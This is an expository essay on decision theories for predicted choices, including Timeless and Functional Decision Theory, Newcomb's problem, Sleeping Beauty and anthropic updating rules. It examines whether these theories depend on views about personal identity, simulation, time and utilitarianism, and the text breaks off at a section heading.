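# What a decision theory for predicted choices must assume about anthropics, simulation, personal identity and utility

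## What is choice under prediction, and what would count as a commitment?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most of its problems, the agent's reasoning has no effect on the circumstances it faces. Whether it rains, for example, doesn't depend on whether one decides to take an umbrella. In a smaller class of problems, somebody has already predicted the choice and arranged the outcomes to fit the prediction. The two established theories, causal and evidential decision theory, recommend opposite choices in these problems, and several writers have proposed replacements. The best known is Timeless Decision Theory (TDT), in which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation that its decision process carries out. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) is the main statement of the theory. Functional Decision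 Theory (FDT), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a later version of the idea. In Updateless Decision Theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, the agent follows the policy that was best before it observed anything.

Defenders of these theories often also hold views about what one may infer from one's own existence, about simulated worlds, about persons as patterns of information, and about utilitarian ethics. Someone attracted to the rule for choosing may wonder how many of these other views they must also accept. Answering that requires some vocabulary from each debate.

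### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone (one-boxing) or both the closed box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this. Yudkowsky's telling adds that the predictor was right in all of a thousand earlier games. The predictor has left by the time the agent chooses, and the agent can't change what is in the boxes.

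| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the values of the possible outcomes. The choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty, so CDT recommends taking both.

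Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent choosing it. One-boxing is strong evidence that the closed box is full, and two-boxing that it is empty, so EDT recommends taking only the closed box.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about one term in a formula. To score an act, both multiply the probability of each possible state of the world, if one performs the act, by the utility of the result, and add up the products. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, evidential theorists take this probability to be an ordinary conditional probability, P(state | act), while causal theorists take it to be a causal probability. In Robert Stalnaker's version, the causal probability is the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act.

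Suppose utility equals dollars and the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. On the evidential reading, one-boxing scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. On the causal reading, the closed box has the same probability *p* of being full whichever act the agent chooses, so one-boxing scores 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing scores 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, which is higher for every value of *p*. The puzzle does not depend on an infallible predictor, because on the evidential reading one-boxing scores higher whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

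One-boxers point out that people who choose as they do end up rich. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some of them grant that a rational person would try to become disposed to one-box before the predictor makes the prediction, but still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are in place.

EDT also has trouble with an example that Yudkowsky uses, in which a gene makes people both inclined to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers; among non-carriers, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of abstainers. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, so EDT, at least in its simple form, advises against it, even though chewing lowers the risk for both groups. Yudkowsky offers TDT as a theory that recommends both one-boxing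 and chewing the gum.

The same conflict can arise without a predictor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If two isolated players know that they think alike, one player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but has no effect on whether the other does.

### Sleeping Beauty

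In Newcomb's problem the agent knows who and where it is, but in other problems it doesn't. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin to determine how often they wake her. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first waking. Every waking feels the same to her. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

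The argument for 1/2 is that waking gives her no reason to change her credence (degree of belief) in heads. It was 1/2 before the experiment, and she knew all along that she would wake at least once, so waking rules out neither heads nor tails.

Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. She could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour one day over the other, so P(T1) = P(T2). Elga then notes that the researchers could toss the coin after the Monday waking, since they have to wake her on Monday in any case. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads should be 1/2, so P(H1) = P(T1). The three probabilities are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

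Someone who answers 1/2 and divides the probability of tails equally between the two days accepts Elga's first step but must reject the second. She gives Monday a probability of 3/4, so on learning that it is Monday she must raise her credence in heads to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. The answer 1/3 is odd too, because on Sunday Beauty can foresee that her credence in heads will drop on Monday, although she will learn no new fact about the world in the meantime. Elga accepts this and explains that the drop occurs because Beauty's own position in time has become relevant to the outcome of the toss.

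Long-run frequencies do not settle what credence Sleeping Beauty should have in heads. Over many repetitions, a third of the wakings follow heads, but half of the experiments do. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) notes that the frequency argument can therefore support either answer, depending on whether one counts wakings or experiments. Arguments from bets similarly depend on how Beauty makes decisions.

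### Three rules for updating on one's own existence

Beauty's uncertainty about whether it is Monday or Tuesday concerns self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is within a world, not about which world is actual. Someone makes an anthropic update when she changes her credence about the world because she finds herself existing with certain observations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two main rules for such updates, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) and the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, an observer reasons as if she were randomly drawn from a "reference class" of observers, and the results depend on how wide that class is.

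*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the rules by the likelihood each assigns, meaning the probability of one's evidence if a given world is actual. Let *n* be the number of observers in that world who have the evidence, and *N* the total number of observers in it. An "observer" can be a person at a moment, so Beauty's two wakings on tails count as two observers.

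| Rule | Likelihood of the evidence in a given world |
|---|---|
| SIA | proportional to *n* |
| SSA, widest reference class | *n* / *N* |
| SSA, narrowest reference class | 1 if *n* is at least 1, otherwise 0 |

One multiplies these likelihoods by the prior probabilities of the worlds and rescales the results to sum to 1, as in any Bayesian calculation.

The post traces the differences to two prior questions: how likely I was to exist if this world is actual, and how likely I was, given that I exist in it, to be any particular one of its observers. Someone who thinks her existence was more likely the more observers there are, and that she could equally have been any of them, multiplies *N* by *n*/*N* and arrives at SIA. If she treats her existence as guaranteed but keeps the equal chances, she gets SSA with the widest reference class. If she treats her existence as guaranteed and thinks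 she could only have been the observer she is, she gets SSA with the narrowest reference class.

In Sleeping Beauty, *n* is 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so SIA weights the two results 1 to 2 and gives heads 1/3. Both forms of SSA give heads 1/2 if Beauty's wakings are the only observer-moments. If each world also contains 98 other observer-moments, such as those of the researchers, the likelihoods under the widest reference class become 1/99 on heads and 2/100 on tails. This puts heads at about 0.336, close to SIA's answer.

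A slightly different case separates all three. LessWrong's *Self Indication Assumption* illustrates SIA with a coin that creates one observer on heads and two on tails. Suppose instead that heads creates one observer, in a green room, and tails creates ten, one in a green room and nine in grey rooms. An observer wakes in the dark, then switches on the light and sees green. Her credence in heads should be as follows.

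| Rule | In the dark | After seeing green |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| SSA, widest | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SSA, narrowest | 1/2 | 1/2 |

SIA favours worlds with many observers in one's own position. SSA with the widest reference class favours worlds where a large share of observers are in that position. With the narrowest class, SSA only rules out worlds where nobody has one's evidence, and there are no such worlds here.

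### Copies and persons

Armstrong also discusses a version of Sleeping Beauty in which a coin flip determines whether one or two copies of her are created, in separate identical rooms. Predictors raise a similar issue, because one way to predict somebody is to run an accurate model of them. Whether a copy or model of a person *is* that person depends on the account of personal identity, and three accounts matter here.

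Bodily accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls "brute-physical", say that a future being is you if it has your body or is the same living organism. Psychological-continuity accounts say that you are the future being whose beliefs, memories and preferences descend from yours in the right causal way. Division is a problem for these accounts. If surgeons could transplant the two halves of your brain into two heads, each recipient would be continuous with you, yet one person cannot be identical with two. The more common repair is a non-branching clause: a future being is you only if it is continuous with you and nobody else at that time is. In *Non-branching personal persistence*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that any account on which persistence consists in an impersonal continuity that can hold from one to many needs such a clause to avoid either contradictions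 about identity or two persons sharing one body. Gustafsson also argues that earlier formulations of the clause fail.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) drops the demand for uniqueness. He defines a person as the pattern and process going on in a head and body, whatever machinery supports it: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved." An exact copy is then the same person, just as a sentence in two books is one sentence. Once the copies have lived apart for a while and diverged, they are two people, and Moravec says that killing one of them after a year would be murder.

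These accounts disagree about what happens when a machine harmlessly scans someone and builds an exact duplicate. On the bodily account, the original is the person and the duplicate is someone new. Defenders of the non-branching account disagree about whether copying preserves continuity, but if it does, the person has branched and neither being is her. On the pattern account, both beings are her for a moment.

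None of this settles whom she should care about. Derek Parfit and others hold that a person can have a selfish reason to care about someone who is psychologically continuous with her, even if that someone is not her.

### Having a utility function and being a utilitarian

A decision theory represents what an agent cares about with a utility function, which expresses the agent's preferences as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theorems showing that if preferences among acts meet certain constraints, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), then some probability function and utility function give expected utilities that agree with those preferences. The constraints restrict how preferences relate to one another but leave open what the agent cares about. Utilitarianism, by contrast, is the moral theory that what matters is wellbeing and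 that everyone's counts equally.

Armstrong distinguishes four idealised Beauties. The first serves a single cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips. The second is a total utilitarian, who maximises the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and the third is an average utilitarian, who maximises that sum divided by the number of agents. The fourth is selfish and cares about no other version of herself. All four can maximise expected utility, though only the second and third are utilitarians. If Beauty on Monday can give up one chocolate so that Beauty on Tuesday gets three, both utilitarians make the trade if only chocolate is at stake, since the number of agents stays the same. The selfish Beauty refuses, and the Beauty who serves a cause considers only how the trade affects the number of paperclips.

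The selfish Beauty's preference is also indexical, meaning that it is about what happens to "me", which no description of the world from outside can express. She and her copy would both say "everything to me", but each would want a different outcome. The same is true of two people who live in different countries and both believe in "my country, right or wrong".

### Four relations and a test

Accepting one part of a theory doesn't always commit someone to the rest. Yudkowsky writes of his own proposal that using its diagrams to analyse Newcomb's problem "does not commit one to espousing the timeless decision algorithm". We can also ask whether accepting a decision theory commits someone to views on more distant subjects, and the theory can relate to such a view in any of four ways.

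A theory *needs* a view if it cannot give its recommendations without that view. CDT, for example, needs the view that there are facts, or at least reasonable beliefs, about what an act would bring about, because otherwise its formula has no probabilities to use. A theory *rules out* a view if nobody can consistently hold both. CDT rules out the view that an act's being good news is in itself a reason to do it.

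A theory *accepts a view only in combination* with something else if the two are consistent but lead to choices that the theory's defenders can endorse only when a further condition holds. EDT with anthropic updating may be an example. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the usual objections to combining EDT with SIA, or with the widest form of SSA, apply only under certain conditions, most notably that the agent is altruistic towards others in the same epistemic situation. Finally, a theory is *neutral* if it works equally well with the view and with its rivals. The same post gives the example of updateless EDT, which tells the agent to follow the policy that is best by its prior. Because the agent's choices never depend on its updated credences, it can adopt any of the three anthropic rules without acting differently.

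To find out which relation holds, one can keep the decision rule and the decision problem fixed, replace the further view with a rival, and see whether any recommendation changes. The decision rule should stay fixed because changing it can cancel the effect of changing the further view. Armstrong points out that an evidential theorist who uses SSA generally reaches the same decisions as a causal theorist who uses SIA, so someone who changed both the decision rule and the anthropic rule could see no difference in behaviour and wrongly conclude that neither rule affects it.

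A theory may be neutral between two views even if switching from one to the other changes its recommendation. An agent that wants paperclips will choose differently from one that wants money, yet the same formula serves both. The theory needs some utility function, but it doesn't matter which. A theory needs one particular view if the rival view leaves it with no answer, or makes it give up an answer that its defenders regard as essential, such as one-boxing. An unchanged recommendation in a single problem is little evidence of neutrality, because the two views may lead to different recommendations in another. To show that a theory is neutral in general, one has to argue from the form of its rule, as one can for the updateless agent.

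## What does Timeless Decision Theory itself assume?

Yudkowsky builds TDT from causal diagrams, which researchers already used for problems without predictors. Each node in a causal diagram stands for something that can vary, such as whether it rained or whether the pavement is wet, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to answer "what if" questions with these diagrams. To find out what would happen if somebody hosed down the pavement, you set the pavement node to "wet", cut the arrows that lead into it, and recalculate everything downstream. Wet pavement is normally evidence of rain, but not when somebody has hosed it down, so cutting the arrows keeps the change from affecting the rain node.

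In these terms, CDT evaluates an option by setting the node for the agent's physical act. TDT adds a node to the diagram and sets that one instead.

### A node for an unknown answer

Yudkowsky uses an example of two calculators to show what he thinks ordinary diagrams leave out. One calculator is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, but haven't done the multiplication. Someone tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each number a probability of 1/2 of appearing on each screen.

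An ordinary causal diagram traces both calculators back to the factory that made them. By a standard rule for such diagrams, if neither of two events causes the other and you know everything about their common causes, learning about one event gives you no more information about the other. The probability that both screens show 669,186 would then be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the probability that they show different numbers would be 1/2. These probabilities are wrong, because you know the screens will agree if the calculators work, even without knowing what they will show.

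The screens share the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky gives that answer its own node, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents uncertainty about logic. You already have all the information that determines the answer, but you haven't worked it out. Yudkowsky calls the answer the "Platonic output", but denies claiming that computations have a Platonic existence. He adds the node because the diagram gives the wrong probabilities without it.

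Timeless Decision Theory then treats a decision as the output of a computation. Its example is Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy exactly. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, then run the copy through Newcomb's problem. They put the million in the closed box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. In the causal graph, one node stands for the output of Andy's decision computation. Arrows lead from it to the copy's choice and to Andy's, and another leads from the copy's choice to the contents of the box.

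TDT tells Andy to choose as if he were setting the output node. The shortest statement of the rule, in Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), is "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", including its output wherever else it runs. The post defines the expected utility of an output *a* as follows:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(this computation returns *a* □→ *o* | rest of universe)

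The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of each, and X □→ Y means "if X were true, Y would be true". The agent returns whichever output scores highest. To find the probabilities, she takes as given what she knows about the starting state of her computation, including its goals. She then sets the output node to *a*, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates everything downstream.

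This is the core of the theory, not a complete algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones the formal version in his 2010 paper because he wants to add steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability (roughly, that a choice should still look best once one has settled on it), but the paper ends without those steps.

### Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the prediction doesn't always match the output of the agent's computation, so Yudkowsky draws a probabilistic arrow from the output node to the prediction. He considers this somewhat ad hoc, since causal diagrams were not designed for uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics. Setting the node to "one-box" gives the closed box a 99% chance of being full, and setting it to "two-box" gives it a 1% chance. The expected utilities are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's. But EDT reaches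 them by treating the choice as evidence, whereas in TDT the probability varies because the prediction is downstream of the node the agent sets.

The two theories disagree about the chewing-gum case, in which one gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Yudkowsky points out that chewing can be evidence of the gene only if people with and without it decide differently. In a population of causal decision theorists, everyone who had read the medical research would chew, so chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore supposes that the gene determines which of two decision procedures a person runs. Carriers run one that returns "chew", and everyone else runs one that returns "avoid".

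In the resulting diagram, one arrow runs from the gene to the abscesses and another to the person's act, because the gene determines which procedure the person uses. No arrow connects the gene to the output of either procedure. If the carriers' procedure had returned "avoid", the same people would still have carried the gene, and more of them would have died.

Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene, and that an agent who has not yet decided whether to chew thinks she has a 50% chance of carrying it. With the death rates from Yudkowsky's example, her estimated risk of death under each theory is as follows.

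| | If she chews | If she avoids gum |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, simple form | 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% | 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% |
| TDT | 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% |

TDT recommends chewing, as CDT does. If the agent knows enough about her own procedure to conclude that she carries the gene, TDT's figures become 89% and 99%, and chewing is still better. TDT therefore follows only those correlations between an act and an outcome that run through the output of the agent's computation. The gene's correlation with chewing is excluded because a gene, unlike a predictor, does not work out what that output will be.

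This treatment assumes some self-knowledge. Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) discusses a version of the problem in which the gene causes a taste for cigarettes. An agent who notices that she wants to smoke already has the evidence about her genes, so smoking gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky concedes that the theory as formulated does not cover an agent who can't observe her own utility function.

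### What the derivation used

The two calculations relied on the following assumptions:

- Uncertainty about logical facts can take the form of probabilities.
- The same computation always has the same output.
- The agent's choice is the output of a computation, and she knows the starting state of that computation.
- Some other process, such as a predictor, computes the same thing or reliably tracks it.
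- "If this computation returned *a*" has a usable meaning, even for outputs that the computation won't return.
- The agent should maximise expected utility.

The fourth assumption, that some other process tracks the agent's computation, is about the decision problem rather than the theory. Without such a process, setting the computation's output has the same consequences as setting the agent's physical act, so TDT gives the same advice as CDT.

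Nothing on the list concerns observers, persons or simulated worlds. Unlike the rules for anthropic updating, the formula doesn't count observers, and it has no term for the probability of being one instance of the computation rather than another. Andy's copy appears in the story because an exact copy makes the shared computation easy to see. Yudkowsky later replaces the copy with a predictor that reaches Andy's answer by a shorter calculation, without simulating him, and the recommendation stays the same. He says that whether an uploaded copy is "really you" is "wholly orthogonal" to his essay. He also leaves open how to assign prior probabilities to the outputs of computations, and suggests that for now one could "ask a human mathematician".

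### Accepting the diagram but not the rule

Yudkowsky can say that his diagrams don't commit anyone to his decision rule because a diagram only expresses beliefs. Anyone, including Andy, who gives a 60% probability to Andy one-boxing should give the same probability to the box being full. A causal theorist can agree and still, when she chooses, set the node for her physical act rather than the output node. The contents of the box aren't downstream of her act, so she takes both boxes. The choice therefore depends on the decision rule as well as the diagram.

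The distinction weakens one defence of the theory. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* considers the charge that TDT simply assumes one-boxing when it lets all instances of a computation vary together. The post replies that, as the calculator example shows, a causal diagram must include the shared node to give the right probabilities. This is a good argument for the diagram, but it can't establish the rule if one can accept the diagram and reject the rule.

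Yudkowsky's paper does offer separate arguments for the rule, one of which concerns the predictions an agent makes while deliberating. Suppose the predictor has filled the closed box in 63 of 100 earlier games, and an undecided causal theorist takes 63% as the chance that hers is full, whatever she does. Someone then offers her a third option, which is to take both boxes and also bet $100, at 5-for-1, that the closed box is full. The bet looks attractive to her, but she will lose it, because the predictor has foreseen that she would take both boxes. She can avoid the bet if she knows her own decision in advance. But then she expects one-boxing to yield nothing, and if she tried it once out of curiosity she would find a million dollars, whereas a TDT agent who tried the option she normally rejects would get what she predicted.

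Yudkowsky also imagines a causal theorist answering with a different test, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the "one box" button for her. She then gets nothing, just as CDT predicted. Each side's test confirms its own theory, because they disagree about what it means to suppose that the agent had chosen otherwise. Yudkowsky grants that observation can't decide between the theories, since each correctly predicts the consequences of the act that the agent actually performs. He also argues that agents who follow TDT win on such problems, but this won't persuade a causal theorist who thinks that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Accepting the rule for this reason therefore requires an assumption that the diagram doesn't, namely that we should judge a way of imagining alternatives partly by how well its users do.

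### Does "timeless" require a view about time?

The name "Timeless Decision Theory" suggests a metaphysical view of time, as does some of Yudkowsky's language. He describes reality as a "timeless crystal" that contains all events, a picture he borrows from relativity, and writes that the future is as determined as the past. Many philosophers disagree. Some hold that only the present exists, and others that the future is still open.

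Yudkowsky uses the picture to argue against the word "change". An egg changes if it is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. The agent's choice can't change the contents of the box in this sense, so causal theorists conclude that she should ignore any connection between her choice and the contents. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can change the future in this sense either, since it turns out only one way, yet people don't conclude that their decisions are irrelevant to it. He proposes saying instead that a decision *determines* an outcome, even one that is already fixed.

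In the writer Martin Gardner's variation on Newcomb's problem, the second box is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. The agent wins the million if the number is prime, but she can't check whether it is. The predictor picked a prime only if it expected her to one-box. Gardner observes that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that we can't change our own decisions either, because the output of a given computation is as fixed as whether a given number is prime.

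Timeless Decision Theory does not need to assume that the past and future are real. An agent who believes that only the present is real can still be uncertain what her computation will return, and still believe that the prediction depended on it. The formula has no term for the reality of past or future events, so it still gives $990,000 and $11,000. "Timeless" is best read as describing the output node. The result of a computation, like the product of 678 and 987, has no date, so the node can be upstream of both yesterday's prediction and today's choice without anything acting backwards in time.

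The theory has trouble with a strong view of free will on which nothing about the agent beforehand, including her reasoning, determines her choice or even makes it likely. Someone who holds that view has no reason to draw the output node, but also can't explain why the predictor keeps being right. Milder forms of indeterminism are less of a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say in *Functional Decision Theory* that randomness in the agent weakens the link between choice and prediction but doesn't eliminate it.

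### What Functional Decision Theory restates and changes

FDT keeps the central idea of TDT. The agent asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome, and Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as follows:

FDT(P, G, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a* ) ]

P stands for the agent's beliefs, *x* for what she has observed, and V for the value of the outcome. E is the probability-weighted average, and G is a graph of what depends on what. "Do" is Pearl's operation of setting a node's value and recalculating everything that depends on it. The function appears inside its own definition, but this is harmless because the agent can have a node for the function's output before she knows what that output is.

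The paper also calls the relevant kind of connection *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something different if the calculator had displayed something different. Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, making the Paris one green would not have made the Tokyo one green.

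Under CDT and EDT, an agent updates on what she sees and then evaluates her options in the worlds that remain. FDT's formula instead uses the observation to select which node to set, namely the output of the function *given that observation*, without first ruling out any worlds. The difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor has supplied the million only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who sees two full boxes should take both, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the most common view. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000, because agents whose function returns "take both" when they see two full boxes almost never see two full boxes.

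According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, TDT already had a similar feature, in that the agent recalculates any fact that depends on her output, even one she knows. In a case from Derek Parfit, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay once they reach the city. TDT tells the traveller to pay even after arriving safely. FDT builds this behaviour into its formula, and its creators prefer a version that, like UDT, chooses among whole policies (rules that assign an act to each possible observation).

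FDT adds no assumptions about value. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that covers any theory on which agents maximise expected utility. This includes EDT, CDT and FDT, which differ only in how the agent should imagine the consequences of her options. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations.

### What if the computation had returned something else?

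FDT takes the graph G as an input, and neither FDT nor TDT explains in general how to obtain it. An agent who considers two-boxing and then one-boxes has considered what would have happened if a fixed computation had returned something it doesn't return. This resembles asking what the world would be like if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and decision theorists often call them logical counterfactuals. Standard logic doesn't help with them, because a contradiction implies every statement.

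Yudkowsky criticises CDT for imagining worlds in which the same computation gives different results in two places. He admits that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds, one for each option she rejects. He argues that she doesn't know which worlds are impossible while she deliberates, whereas a causal theorist can see that her own imagined worlds are inconsistent. This explains how a TDT agent can deliberate without knowingly contradicting herself, but not what else would be true in the worlds she imagines.

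An agent who draws every inference that seems valid can reach a false conclusion about her options. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent whose sixth option is worth 6 and whose seventh is worth 7. After evaluating the seventh, she considers the sixth and reasons, "I always choose the best option, and one option is worth 7. So if I choose the sixth, it must be worth at least 7." Every step is valid, but the conclusion is false. Cutting the arrows into the output node blocks this argument, because the agent may no longer infer anything about why she would have chosen as she did. She still needs a graph that shows which arrows to cut and which to follow.

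*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the most detailed account of why such a graph is hard to find. It discusses UDT, which relies on logical counterfactuals in the same way. To draw the graph from a detailed physical description of the world, one would have to recognise every process that runs the agent's algorithm, even if the algorithm were disguised or written in another programming language. Finding exact copies would not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might act on a rough model of the agent without running the agent's algorithm at all.

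Soares and Fallenstein also examine a method that needs no graph. It searches for mathematical proofs of statements of the form "if the agent's algorithm returns this policy, that outcome follows", starting with the best outcome, and selects the first policy for which it finds a proof. The method fails on a program that always picks "Low" from the options High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never picks Medium, so the statement "if it picks Medium, the outcome is 3" counts as true because its first half is false. The method can therefore select Medium as the best option.

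This failure disappears when the method evaluates its own choices. If it found a proof that it would not select some policy, it would select that policy, so no such proof can exist as long as arithmetic is consistent. But the method needs unlimited computing power and has trouble with chance events. It can also lose to a less capable opponent. In one game, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers sum to 10 or less. A human who trusts a machine using the method to predict her writes 9, and the machine predicts this and writes 1.

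A reader's 2009 comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had already used this kind of strategic dependence to object to TDT. In the comment's example, a player submits a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that run TDT. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, and a lone defector gets 6. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing another TDT program or the submitted one, and has no other information about which it will face. If the submitted program runs CDT, cooperating gives a TDT program an expected 2.5 and defecting gives it 1. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program defects and collects 6. A submitted TDT program would have collected 5, so an agent who follows TDT should submit a program that does not run TDT.

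Yudkowsky's reply saves the theory by narrowing its scope. He replied that the original theory covers only problems in which other parties respond directly to what the agent decides. In the reader's example, they respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. He conceded that who "acts first" in such cases was an open question.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They call working out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and ordinary people can often tell when somebody is predicting them. These examples show that workable heuristics exist, but not that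 there is a correct answer for the heuristics to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether a satisfactory method exists.

Pearl's methods offer a way to learn causal arrows from experiments, but neither Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) nor Functional Decision Theory (FDT) includes a comparable way to find out which of the processes around an agent depend on its reasoning. This gap matters much less in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction depends on the choice by stipulation.

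## Does the predictor's model of you have to be you?

In many versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a copy of the agent. An agent might accept one-boxing because she regards the copy as herself. She thinks she has already chosen once, inside the predictor's machine, and that the predictor filled the box because of that choice. An agent who regards the copy as a stranger, or as just a program, might conclude that Timeless Decision Theory is of no use to her.

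Both agents conflate the claim that the model computes the same function as the agent, so that its output matches hers, with the claim that the model is the same person as the agent, existing in a second place. TDT and FDT use only the first claim.

### Newcomb's problem under three accounts of identity

Suppose the predictor scans the agent at 7 a.m., runs the resulting model through the problem, fills the box or leaves it empty, and deletes the model. Hardware faults reverse the model's answer in 1% of runs. At 8 a.m. the agent chooses. Any money goes to the person standing at the boxes, who wants it for herself.

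| Account of identity | Is the model the person at the boxes? | TDT's value for one-boxing | TDT's value for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | No | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Psychological, non-branching | No | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Pattern | Yes, until their experiences diverge | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The figures depend on how likely the box is to be full, given each output of the function, and on what the money is worth to the person who receives it. Neither depends on which account of identity is right. On the non-branching account, if the scan caused branching, the woman at the boxes may not be the woman who walked in at 7 a.m. She will still be the one who spends the money, and the prediction still depends on what her function returns.

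If the predictor paid the model instead of the agent, a selfish agent would want to know whether the model was her. But that is a question about what she values, and she would have to ask it under any decision theory.

We can also keep the person the same and change the function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) mentions a predictor who goes by the agent's past actions. Suppose the agent played the same game last year and chose on a whim, and has since worked out a rule for such choices. She is the same person as last year's player on both the bodily and psychological accounts. But her present function did not produce last year's choice, so TDT gives her no reason to treat the prediction as depending on what she decides now, and it tells her to take both boxes.

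### Calculators, twins and notes on paper

Two calculators working the same sum, like the pair in Mongolia and on Neptune, show that dependence doesn't require persons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine another pair on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. These two weren't even made in the same factory, yet we still expect their answers to agree, and we don't have to think they are one calculator.

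In an example from the same paper, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. The FDT agent reasons that the two of them will reach the same conclusion, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Both figures include only her own winnings, though she might count the twin's as well if she thought they were one person.

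Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent has, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, which may be a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper. Notes on paper have no experiences. But if they record how the agent reasons and what she wants, and the predictor can work out from them what she will choose, the prediction depends on her function just as it would if the predictor had simulated her. Yudkowsky likewise connects the node for a computation's output to any physical process that reliably computes the answer, whether in a calculator, a brain or pencil marks.

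One commenter on MacAskill's post suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might have to be conscious itself. Even if that is true, it doesn't change the calculation, because TDT's formula has no term for whether the model is conscious.

### When do two processes compute the same function?

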